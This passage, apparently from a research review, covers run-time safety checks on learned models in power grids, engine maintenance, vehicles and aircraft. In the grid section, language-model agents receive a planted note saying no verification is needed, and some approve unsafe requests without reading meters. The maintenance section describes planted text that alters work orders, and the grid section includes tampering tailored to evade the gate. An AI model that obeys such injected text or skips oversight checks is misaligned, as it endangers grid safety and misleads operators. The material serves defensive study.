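The estimator did much better when Xia gave all the solar systems' reports far less weight. It then approved 10.4% of unsafe requests, close enough to 8.4% that chance could explain the difference. However, reweighting requires knowing in advance which data to distrust. When the attacker controlled only the systems making the request, the reweighted estimator did better than the direct test, because it could use honest reports from the others.

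The results also depended on which meters were used and how many. When Xia's gate picked the points with the highest estimated voltages instead of the largest predicted rises, the share of unsafe requests that passed the meter test rose from 3.2% to 15%. An attacker who can lower the estimate at a dangerous point can also keep that point from being picked. Using more meters caught more unsafe requests, but it also made it more likely that meter error would cause a safe request to be rejected. Going from one meter to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests that the whole gate approved from 19% to 0.2%, and raised the share of safe requests it rejected from 11% to 37%.

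Each direct test takes about 0.2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 0.18 seconds for a new estimate. The difference hardly matters in practice because requesting the meter readings takes minutes.

### Wrong records and a small test action

Grid records can also be wrong without tampering. An error in the recorded properties of a line can make the predicted voltage rise too small, and a meter reading taken before the action can't reveal that. The gate therefore carries out a quarter or half of the request and measures what happens. If half the request should raise the voltage by 0.009 and it rises by 0.014, the model is wrong. A constant meter error doesn't matter because it affects the readings before and after the test action equally.

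The table shows the share of unsafe requests approved. The last three columns add the stated tests to the ordinary check.

| Error | Ordinary check | Meter test | Test action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified reports from all solar systems | 95% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Solar system recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 21% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% above the recorded value | 24% | 12% | 23% | 10% |
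| Solar system's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's setting misreported | 14% | 1% | 14% | 1% |

The test action did almost nothing against falsified reports, because they distorted the estimated voltage but left the predicted rise nearly correct.

Errors in the recorded phase were the hardest to catch. These grids deliver power on three sets of wires, called phases, each with its own voltage. If the records put a solar system on the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wires. The meters are independent of the solar systems' reports, but the labels that link meters to phases come from the same records, so the gate may also misinterpret the meter readings.

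A larger test action would make such errors easier to detect. In most of the missed cases, the gate had tested only a quarter of the requested change, and the difference between the predicted and observed change was typically less than twice the measurement noise. But a test action changes the real grid and could itself exceed the limit, so the gate tests half the request only if that would be safe even with a rise 1.5 times as large as predicted. In the simulations, test actions never exceeded the limit when the data were correct, but exceeded it in 0.1% of the runs with a wrong phase.

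With either of two larger errors, a wrong switch position or a wrong capacitor status, the records disagreed with the measurements so much that the ordinary check approved no unsafe requests. But it also rejected all the safe requests in the switch cases and 57% of those in the capacitor cases, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records.

### Tampering aimed at the gate itself

The attacker in these tests was trying to fool the ordinary check. Xia then assumed an attacker who knew the new gate's rules and settings, but not the meter readings, and tailored the tampering to get past the gate. Against this attacker, the gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. The rise it predicted still depended partly on the solar systems' reports, so false reports could make the predicted rise smaller than the real one. The test action didn't expose the tampering either.

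Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the export limits that the operator had set. The gate then approved 20% of unsafe requests when the tampering was aimed at it, and 11% on the same new cases when the tampering was aimed at the ordinary check. An estimator with the same meter readings approved 78% when the tampering was aimed at it, and the version that gave the reports less weight approved 36%. Most of the gate's remaining mistakes were small. It approved 1.7% of the requests that would exceed the limit by more than 0.5%.

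The 20% isn't an upper limit, because the attacker chose from 18 prepared versions of the tampering for each case, and a wider search might find a more effective one. Xia had also predicted that at least 90% of these attacks would change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range.

### Language models that could read the meters

Xia also used language models as the proposer. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a request, read meters and carry out a test action. They could skip any of these steps.

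A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request under tampering. The language models read meters in at least 89% of cases. When the readings were higher than the estimate, the models reduced the request, rejected it or referred it to a person. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under tampering led to a violation.

The AI models were less reliable when the request came with a planted note saying that no verification was needed. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none at the location where the grid model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. When the records listed a solar system on the wrong phase, Haiku's decisions led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet's in one and Opus's in none.

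Adding the gate's rules to the models' instructions didn't clearly help. Violations from wrong phase records went from four, one and none to one, four and two, and numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Enforcing the gate outside the models was more effective, cutting violations from eight to one over 330 decisions on unsafe requests.

Because the models were cautious, they allowed only 68–76% of the requested extra exports in safe cases with correct data. The trusting script, with the gate in place, allowed 96%.

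In a last experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. When it was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 among 164 unsafe requests for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet. Nearly all of these were requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of wrong phase records. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, but the script then couldn't release anything.

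### Generator schedules from neural networks

Grid operators also must decide how much each generator should produce. Finding the cheapest schedule that satisfies the full power-flow equations and every limit is a slow calculation called optimal power flow. A neural network can propose a schedule much faster, and testing a schedule is easier than finding the best one. To test a schedule, the software solves the power-flow equations for the proposed settings and compares the resulting voltages, line loadings and generator outputs with their limits.

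*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) applied this test to three neural networks on the 14-bus grid, all trained only on normal demand. If a schedule broke a limit, the software calculated how each setting affected the violation, adjusted the settings and solved the equations again, up to 40 times. The table gives averages over normal demand and four unusual conditions, such as extreme weather.

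| Network | Schedules within all limits | After correction | Time with test only | Time with test and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepOPF | 46.0% | 100% | 33 ms | 70 ms |
| PINN | 21.4% | 100% | 29 ms | 68 ms |
| FSNet | 98.8% | 100% | 64 ms | 64 ms |

A conventional solver took 220 milliseconds. Under normal demand, all three networks produced acceptable schedules at least 99.6% of the time, but DeepOPF and PINN produced none in extreme weather or under light demand, a drop that the averages don't show.

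The correction ignores cost, and the corrected schedules cost 1–10% more than the best ones a solver found from five starting points. The method also isn't guaranteed to find an acceptable schedule within 40 attempts, and Afrin and Ardakanian haven't tested it on larger grids. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) describes another approach, which starts from a schedule known to be safe. It moves the neural network's proposal in a straight line towards that schedule and uses repeated halving to find a point within the limits.

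Solving the power-flow equations for every proposal loses much of the speed gained by using a neural network. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, measured this on grids with 57 to 793 buses. Neural networks that needed a power-flow solution afterwards were 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver. Those that predicted every voltage directly were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster, but the power in their answers didn't balance exactly. On the largest grid, the predicted power at individual loads was off by more than 10% on average.

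A test that needs less computation is to put the predicted voltages into the equations and calculate how far supply and demand are out of balance at each bus. Puech and colleagues did this for several networks on a 118-bus grid. Under ordinary conditions, the average imbalance for their own network, GENCO, was below 1% of the average power at a bus, but the largest imbalances were often several times that average power, so a low average gives little assurance about any single prediction.

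The imbalance can also be zero automatically, as it is when a pipe's outflow is calculated by subtraction. Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers*, point out that the usual formulation sets some generator outputs to whatever balances the equations. They instead model each generator's current as a function of its settings and the voltage. The currents at every bus must then add up to zero, as must the angle differences around every loop of lines, so an error cannot disappear in this way at any bus.

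Giraud and colleagues also tried to limit violations before deployment by calculating a bound that holds for every demand level in a chosen range. For one 793-bus network, the worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05 times the nominal voltage, but the proven bound was 0.35 times, even after training designed to reduce it. The true worst case may be much smaller, but a bound this large can't replace testing each schedule.

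## Engine-life predictions that may not rise or fall too fast

The grid checks test one command at a time. An engine wears out over hundreds of flights, and a model predicts its remaining life after each one, so a check can also test whether successive predictions are consistent. Remaining life is the number of cycles left before failure. A cycle is one use of the engine, such as a flight. Nobody knows the true number until the engine fails, but without repair it must fall by one with every cycle.

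*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) bases a run-time check on this law. The system supervises a maintenance agent, a language model that reads the predicted life, looks up procedures and issues work orders. It tests the prediction before the agent receives it, and the agent's decision before the order goes out.

The main test uses NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), which contains sensor records from simulated engines that start healthy and later develop a fault. The test records stop before the failure, and NASA supplies the true remaining life separately. Arunkumar and colleagues used 100 test engines with one operating condition and one type of fault, which gave 10,196 predictions, each based on the last 30 cycles of readings. They also used a harder simulated set with six operating conditions, and real data from a compressor on a metro train.

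### Where the law holds

Before a fault begins, sensor readings are little help in predicting when the engine will fail, so the model caps remaining life at 125 cycles. The capped value stays at 125 until 125 cycles remain, then falls by one with each cycle of use. It therefore never rises and never falls faster than one per cycle.

An engine's remaining life goes up after an overhaul. According to Aviation Week's *Engine MROs Seek Improved EGT Margins*, a typical overhaul recovers about 75% of a new engine's exhaust-temperature margin, the gap between how hot the exhaust runs and its limit. A check that still relied on predictions from before the overhaul would reject correct new ones, so engineers would have to clear those earlier predictions after each overhaul. Other equipment can recover without repair. *A multi-scale lithium-ion battery capacity prediction using mixture of experts*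 (2025) describes batteries whose capacity temporarily rises between charging cycles, so a rule that capacity never rises would be false.

The law also describes an engine's true remaining life, whereas a forecast is an expected value. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. Suppose an engine is equally likely to last 40 or 120 more cycles, so the best forecast is 80. If the next flight reveals faster wear, the best forecast becomes 39. The true remaining life has fallen by one cycle, but the forecast has correctly fallen by 41. A check needs a tolerance for such changes as well as for ordinary error, and it will sometimes reject a forecast that has just become more accurate.

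### Why a fixed range misses a failing engine

A simpler check accepts any prediction between 0 and 125 cycles. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a version with an error band of 27.9 cycles on either side of the prediction, set by conformal calibration to contain the true value 90% of the time. This version raises an alarm if the lower end of the band falls too far below zero. With the calibrated tolerance, only predictions below about 3 cycles raise an alarm.

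Suppose an engine has 15 cycles left and the model reports 70. Many healthy engines have 70 cycles left, so the prediction passes. A higher prediction would only move the band further from zero. The check can raise an alarm when the model correctly reports that an engine is failing, but it misses the more dangerous error of reporting a failing engine as healthy.

The error is obvious from the engine's earlier predictions. If the last five were 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 cycles, the engine should have about 15 cycles left now, so a prediction of 70 is about 55 too high.

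### Comparing a prediction with the engine's own record

ConfGuard makes this comparison as follows:

1. Take the last k predictions that the check accepted for this engine.
2. Subtract from each one the number of cycles since the model made it.
3. Use the median of the results as the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the new prediction is above or below the reference by more than the tolerance.
5. Add the new prediction to the record only if it passes.

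In symbols, if fᵢ is an earlier prediction and jᵢ is its age in cycles, the reference is

A = median(fᵢ − jᵢ).

The one exception is that the check does not subtract the age from predictions near 125 when it tests for a rise, because an engine near the cap may stay there. ConfGuard also keeps the test against zero.

If an engine's last five predictions were 84, 83, 82, 81 and 80 cycles, made 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cycles ago, each implies 79 cycles now, so the median is 79. With a tolerance of 18.2 cycles, the check accepts anything from 60.8 to 97.2, so it rejects a new prediction of 60 and accepts 62. If the 82 had been recorded as 100 by mistake, that entry would imply 97, but the median and the accepted range would stay the same.

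The check does not show whether the new prediction or the record is wrong. If the engine has 39 cycles left and the reference is 79, the check rejects a correct prediction of 39 because it is 40 too low. One cycle later, the correct prediction is 38 and the reference is 78, so the check rejects it again. Both numbers fall by one per cycle, so the gap stays at 40 unless the predictions change or a person intervenes. That person would at least learn that the estimates disagree.

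An error that stays the same from one cycle to the next causes no alarm, as with the cup of tea whose predicted temperature stayed too high. Henry, Dogga and colleagues give an example from a related set of simulated engines in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026). When they withheld all engines with isolated fan faults from training, their model's error on those engines was 19.6 cycles, compared with about 10 to 13 for other faults. The sensor averages it used did not show fan wear clearly, so its estimates stayed near the cap while the engines approached failure. A check on the rate of change would probably pass most of those estimates.

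### Calibrating on whole engine histories

Arunkumar and colleagues tried setting the tolerance from 1,745 predictions for ten held-out, untampered engines. They computed how far each prediction was from its reference and chose the value that 95% of them stayed within. On the test engines, the version that uses the last five predictions then rejected 14% of untampered predictions instead of 5%. For one engine in ten, it rejected about a third of the predictions or more.

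This calibration treats the predictions as independent, but successive predictions for one engine share 29 of their 30 cycles of readings. More importantly, it assumes that every earlier prediction entered the record. In use, a rejected prediction doesn't enter the record, so the reference doesn't adjust and the next few predictions may fail the check too.

The solution is to treat a whole engine history as one case. For each candidate tolerance, engineers run the complete check on each of m histories, starting with an empty record, and note the share L of predictions that it rejects. They choose the smallest tolerance for which

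(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the target, such as 0.05. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible next engine, on which the check would reject everything. With 50 histories and a 5% target, the shares may add up to at most 1.55, an average of 3.1% per engine.

By the same formula, the check needs at least 19 histories. With exactly 19, the shares must add up to zero, so the check may not reject any prediction in any history. With fewer, no tolerance satisfies the condition, and ConfGuard's procedure sets the tolerance to infinity, which turns the check off. A target of 1% needs at least 99 histories.

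The guarantee comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which extended conformal calibration from the chance of a single error to the average of any bounded loss. Its basic theorem requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more lenient. The rejected share can break this condition, because accepting one more prediction changes the later references. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore use a variant from the same paper, which assigns each tolerance the largest share found at that tolerance or any wider one.

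They calibrated on half of the test engines and applied the result to the other half, then swapped the halves. This widened the five-prediction version's tolerance by 40–44% and cut its rejections from 14% to 3.4%. The version in the main test, which uses the last 30 predictions, needed no widening and sent 2.7% of untampered predictions to a person.

The 5% target limits the average rejection rate across engines, and some engines exceed it. In the main test, one engine in ten had at least 7.6% of its predictions rejected. Rejections also cluster late in an engine's life, because the model's predictions are noisier then. In a smaller sample taken after wear had begun, the same version rejected 8% of predictions. An operator who looked only at the 2.7% figure would underestimate the workload from ageing engines.

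Collecting the histories may be difficult. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) puts the cost of accelerated life tests for turbofan engines at millions of dollars. Calibrating ConfGuard's tolerance costs less than training a life model because the test compares predictions with each other and doesn't need the true failure date. But the histories must still come from engines with similar wear and operating conditions.

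UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) contains the metro compressor's readings from normal service, but it covers only one machine and two failures, far short of the 19 histories needed. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore had to calibrate on single predictions, and the check rejected 7.5% of them against a target of 5%. The compressor needs immediate maintenance when it has less than two days left, but the resulting tolerance was 2.5 days, so a prediction of three days would pass even if the compressor's record implied one.

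### What each setting costs

Arunkumar and colleagues assume that every alarm costs $45, for half an hour of a maintenance planner's time at $90 an hour. The table applies this cost to the five-prediction version. The 3.0% in the table is slightly below the 3.4% above because they used the wider of the two calibrated tolerances for all engines.

| Target rejection rate | Tolerance | Untampered predictions rejected | Added cost per decision |
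|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not possible with 50 histories | 0% | $0 |
| 5% | 18.2 cycles | 3.0% | $1.33 |
| 10% | 15.2 cycles | 6.4% | $2.90 |
| 20% | 10.8 cycles | 16.5% | $7.44 |

Tightening the tolerance from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles costs more than five times as much and still lets through errors of ten cycles. The two checks together take less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 23 seconds or so that the language model typically takes per decision.

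The table shows the check's drawbacks but not its benefit, because Arunkumar and colleagues do not report how many of the model's ordinary errors it catches. In tests with tampered sensor readings, the check prevented many more harmful decisions than the fixed range did, but not all of them.

### Slow changes that move the reference

Each new prediction is checked against a reference computed from earlier accepted predictions, so a slow error can shift the reference too. Suppose a deteriorating sensor makes the predictions fall by 7 cycles per cycle, and the last five were 115, 108, 101, 94 and 87. Subtracting each one's age in cycles gives 110, 104, 98, 92 and 86, with a median of 98. A new prediction of 80 is 18 below this reference, so it passes at a tolerance of 18.2. The predictions can keep falling at this rate without an alarm, dropping by 70 in ten cycles.

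A prediction that stops falling also passes. If the model returns 80 every time, the last five predictions imply current values from 75 to 79, and the new 80 is only 3 above their median. The engine could run to failure while the model still predicts 80 cycles. Using 30 predictions widens the gap to 15.5 cycles, but that version's tolerance is about 20, so the prediction still passes.

Arunkumar and colleagues suggest taking the reference from the last human inspection. If the inspector confirmed 80 cycles, the reference would fall by one per cycle whatever the model returned, and a prediction stuck at 80 would set off the 18.2-cycle alarm after 19 cycles. But the reference becomes less reliable over time, because the engine may wear faster or slower than expected.

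Checks that adjust their tolerance instead of their reference have a similar weakness. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, studies a monitor that raises its threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each quiet step, to keep the alarm rate at a chosen level α. If a fault adds c to the residual at every step, the alarm rate settles at

α + c/η,

where η sets how fast the threshold adapts. (This holds until the rate reaches 100%.) With α = 5%, η = 0.5 and c = 0.005, the rate is 6%, however large the fault has become. The alarm rate depends on how fast the fault grows and not on its size.

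### Checking the decision as well as the number

A correct prediction can still lead to a wrong work order. ConfGuard therefore derives its own decision from the error band and compares it with the agent's. The rule is:

- immediate maintenance if the upper end of the band is below 25 cycles
- no action if the lower end is above 60 cycles
- an inspection in all other cases.

For a prediction of 70 cycles, the band runs from 42.1 to 97.9, so the rule calls for an inspection. Suppose the agent reads a misleading service bulletin and orders immediate maintenance, but still correctly reports a remaining life of 70 cycles. A check on the reported number would pass the order because 70 lies inside the band, but the decision check rejects it because the rule calls for an inspection instead.

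The printed rule seems to contain a mistake. The upper end of the band is the prediction plus 27.9, so it is above 25 even when the prediction is zero, and the rule would never order immediate maintenance for these engines. Arunkumar and colleagues put the switch to immediate maintenance at a prediction of about 53 cycles in a separate calculation of how quickly false predictions could trigger needless maintenance. The lower end of the band reaches 25 at that prediction, so their software probably uses the lower end. A prediction of 70 leads to an inspection whichever end is used.

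After a rejection, the agent gets one more attempt with a restricted choice of actions, and a person takes over if that fails too. Arunkumar and colleagues tested five small open-weight language models whose instructions included the rule. On untampered cases, the models' first answers broke the rule 41% to 65% of the time, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule required immediate maintenance or no action. One retry corrected all of these answers. For the model in the main test, the retry reduced the share of cases that went to a person from 46% to 8%.

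In effect, the rule sets the urgency of the work, and the agent handles the rest of the order, which the check doesn't cover. When planted text changed the part number, the technician or the date but left the urgency alone, the attack succeeded in 16% of cases with ConfGuard and 18% without it. Arunkumar and colleagues chose to protect the urgency because they assume that a missed failure costs $50,000, while errors in the other fields cost roughly $100 to $2,000.

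Agents also make such errors without any planted text. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 99 maintenance tasks, including some on aircraft engines. The best combination of model and software completed 80.8% of them, and most of its failures came from planning the steps badly. A check on urgency would miss a badly planned work order with the right urgency.

The decision check can also make things worse when a bad prediction has already passed. Suppose an engine has 20 cycles left but its predictions are stuck at 90. The band runs from 62.1 to 117.9, so the rule calls for no action. If the agent orders an inspection to be safe, the check rejects the order and the retry replaces it with no action. This happens because the rule relies on the same false number as the agent. Falsified data caused the same problem in the grid tests.

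Arunkumar and colleagues suggest removing the retry for engines recorded as near the maintenance threshold, so that a person would settle the disagreement. They have not tested this, and it would not help here, because the engine is also recorded at 90. Accepting any decision more cautious than the rule's would let the inspection go ahead, but it would also allow more needless inspections, since two of the five models never output "no action" when the rule called for it.

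## What happens after an alarm

ConfGuard's retry can replace a cautious inspection with no action, so raising an alarm doesn't by itself make a system safer. The response has to be safe and arrive in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that detecting a problem is useless once nobody can safely intervene. It recommends that engineers specify a threshold, a response, a deadline and a responsible authority for every condition they monitor. The deadline depends on the physical process. A maintenance planner may have days to question an engine-life prediction, while a car may have less than a second to brake.

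### A simple controller behind a complex one

One established design pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller runs the system most of the time because it performs better. A monitor switches to the simple one when the system gets too close to danger. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, who called it the Simplex architecture. Engineers now use the broader term run-time assurance, because the same design can supervise other functions, such as software that combines sensor readings.

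ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) defines two limits for such a system. The outer limit encloses everything that is safe, and crossing it counts as a failure. When the system crosses the inner limit, which is the switching condition, the monitor activates a recovery function. The gap between the limits gives that function room to act before the system reaches the outer one. If the system returns inside the inner limit, the complex controller can take over again. The system might then immediately cross the limit again, so ASTM recommends designing it to prevent rapid switching between the controller and the recovery function.

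In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niz, Andersson and Moreno built a small example with a drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for a learned model, since nobody can predict either one's commands. Before each command reached the drone, the software checked whether the drone could still stop inside the fence after following it. If it couldn't, the software sent a safe command instead.

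The test sometimes took too long, because it used a logic solver with no guaranteed maximum run time. De Niz and colleagues therefore reserved the end of each control period for a short piece of verified code, which orders the drone to hover if no answer has arrived. This kept the drone inside the fence. The delayed command, based on old sensor readings, may still arrive, so the software also needs a rule for when to discard it.

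A check's typical running time doesn't establish that it is fast enough. TwinGridShield's checks usually took well under a millisecond, but the slowest ones must also meet any hard deadline. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that analyses the next possible actions while the system is running. The method has no limit on its computing time, so it suits only systems that can safely wait.

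The complex software must also be unable to interfere with the simple controller. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, recommends protecting the memory and timing of the trusted code, because a correct command at the wrong moment can still cause a crash.

### A time budget for braking

Suppose a car is driving towards a stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead. Its lidar detects the vehicle but its camera doesn't. To avoid reacting to a momentary glitch, the check waits for ten frames of disagreement, which takes 1 second. Switching to a simple braking controller takes another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need 0.4 seconds to build up force. Assume the car keeps its full speed v during this delay t of 1.5 seconds, then slows at a rate a of 5 metres per second squared. It stops in time if

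vt + v²/(2a) ≤ 80 metres.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 30 m | 40 m | 70 m | Stops 10 m before the vehicle |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 37.5 m | 62.5 m | 100 m | Hits it at 14 m/s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 45 m | 90 m | 135 m | Hits it at 23 m/s |

At 25 metres per second, the alarm is correct but too late. Braking takes 62.5 of the 80 metres, which leaves 17.5 metres, or 0.7 seconds, for the whole delay. Switching and building up brake force take 0.5 seconds of that, so the check would have to raise its alarm after two frames instead of ten. At 30 metres per second, no check could prevent the collision, because braking alone takes more than 80 metres. An early alarm would still make the impact less severe.

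The switching condition therefore has to change with speed. At 20 metres per second, the car must begin switching at least 50 metres before the vehicle, and at 25 metres per second at least 75 metres before it. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 97 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so it would hit the vehicle. ASTM warns that such moving limits can be imprecise and may need a safety margin.

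The same reasoning can set requirements for the learned model. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses a car's speed and worst-case braking to work out how early the car must recognize a stop sign. In the example, the detector has to find the sign in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres.

### When no safe fallback exists

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for many cars, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its recovery function has to keep it flying. ASTM's example is an automatic system on US Air Force F-16s that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot counts as the untrusted function here, because pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

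ASTM requires designers to work out where a run-time assurance system can protect the aircraft, and to use it only there. The system can protect the aircraft only where both its monitor and its recovery function work. Suppose a runway check works from 3 kilometres down to 300 metres from the runway, but the aircraft can safely abandon the landing only until it is 600 metres away. The system then protects the aircraft only from 3 kilometres to 600 metres. Between 600 and 300 metres, the check can still raise a correct alarm, but there is no safe response to it. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must close such a gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation there. For the landing system, they could add a second source of position for the last 600 metres.

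Some uncrewed aircraft can deliberately end their flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which the aircraft flies over unpopulated land. If it leaves its permitted area, the safety system terminates the flight before the aircraft reaches a populated area. This protects people on the ground but sacrifices the aircraft, so it would not be acceptable with passengers on board.

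A simple backup controller can replace a bad steering command, but it still needs to know where the road or runway is. If a perception check rejects the only estimate of the aircraft's position, the backup controller has no position to work from. Dario and colleagues note that conventional safety monitors rely on redundant observations, which are hard to obtain for computer vision because there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks. ASTM allows its recovery functions to use only data that the system has already validated. In the grid tests, falsified reports misled both the proposer and the ordinary check, and they could mislead a fallback in the same way.

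### Many alarms for few errors

Waiting for ten frames loses valuable time, but responding to every brief disagreement would cause many false alarms. When errors are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a million outputs. A check catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct outputs. It then raises 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if a share p of outputs is wrong, the check catches a share c of the errors and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

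pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

The next table varies the false-alarm rate and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column assumes ten outputs per second.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million outputs | Share of alarms that are real | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 100 seconds |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 17 minutes |
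| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 2.8 hours |

Experiments can hide this problem because they usually include many more errors than normal use. If 20% of outputs were wrong, as in the runway detector test, the check with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 180,000 real alarms and 8,000 false ones. About 96% of its alarms would be real, although the check would be no better.

One remedy for false alarms is to raise the threshold. At 30 images per second, the runway check's threshold of 9.21 would give a false alarm about every 3 seconds. Reducing this to one per 1,000 hours would take a threshold of about 37. In the altimeter example, which has the same number of degrees of freedom, the same change would raise the largest single error that can pass from 3.7 to 7.4 metres, ignoring noise. This doubling is small compared with the roughly millionfold reduction in false alarms.

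However, that calculation relies on the normal distribution being accurate for extremely rare errors. It would also be wrong if the network were overconfident. With errors 20% larger than stated, there would be a false alarm every three and a half hours. Engineers would need very many normal images to verify the low calculated rate directly.

Requiring two checks to agree also reduces false alarms. If two checks with the original rates made independent mistakes, together they would raise about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones. Nearly half of the alarms would be real, although nine more errors would be missed. But mistakes are often not independent. The camera and lidar detectors, for example, missed the same objects more often than expected by chance. Successive frames are even more likely to share a mistake.

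The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on the consequences of each response. Sending a rejected airflow prediction to a classical solver, or letting the solver take over for a few steps as ANCHOR does, uses only extra computing time. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of airflow predictions and each went to a 25-minute simulation, this would add an average of 15 seconds per prediction. Hard braking can do much more harm. Hawkins warns that a car that stops for a nonexistent sign could be hit from behind, so the detector in his example also has a limit on false detections.

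### When a person receives the alarms

Referring alarms to a person avoids an automatic overreaction, but the person has to find the few real errors among them. Checking 10,089 alarms at one minute each would take 168 hours, or nearly two hours for each real error. At the $45 per alarm assumed for engine maintenance, finding each real error would cost about $5,000.

People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, a problem that hospital staff call alarm fatigue. If an operator dismissed 30% of alarms without looking, a check that detected 90% of errors would stop only 63% of all errors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways monitors fail. It also recommends keeping safety-critical protection on the machine itself, so that the protection still works when central monitoring or remote services fail.

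A full test needs to include the operator, with alarms as rare and as often false as in normal use. Testing the check alone measures how many errors it flags, but not how many the operator corrects.

People also need time to understand a situation. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, and in one of its examples, the pilot of an aircraft with a learned autopilot is the second backup, after an automatic one. A human backup can work at cruising altitude, but it would not work in the braking example at 25 metres per second, where the check has only 0.2 seconds to raise the alarm and the driver would have no time to assess it.

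### What standards and regulators ask for

ASTM's practice, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, distinguishes mandatory rules from recommendations. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active. A designer who follows it must include a monitor that "shall continuously evaluate the Larger System behavior", meaning the behaviour of the aircraft or other system that contains the complex function. The designer must also "quantify and address the impact of timing and latency", from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. An acceptable false-alarm rate is only recommended, and the designer decides what rate is acceptable.

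EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that they cover AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA wrote that the effort spent on assurance "should be commensurate with the safety risk" and listed operational monitoring and human oversight among the relevant evidence. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA also emphasizes detecting inputs unlike the training data. EASA's summary of its proposal does not mention checking answers against physical laws, which is a different test.

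The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, whose current edition ISO issued in December 2024. According to Hawkins, one of its clauses obliges developers to identify requirements that "support the measures ensuring AI safety during operation". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) also interprets ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring monitoring after deployment. The August 2024 draft has sections on technical safety measures during operation and on monitoring a changing environment, but no section heading mentions physical laws.

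According to the draft, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so developers have to build a safety argument for each project. A run-time check could be part of that argument. For example, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor that records violations so engineers can use them to improve the model or its safety rules, and argues that this supports compliance with ISO/PAS 8800.

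For industrial control, ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives more general guidance, covering AI in safety functions across all industries. It is a technical report, a type of ISO document that sets no binding requirements. India adopted it as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). ISO's vehicle document describes TR 5469 as a way to classify AI by its role and by how well existing safety standards apply to the technology. That description does not mention physical laws.

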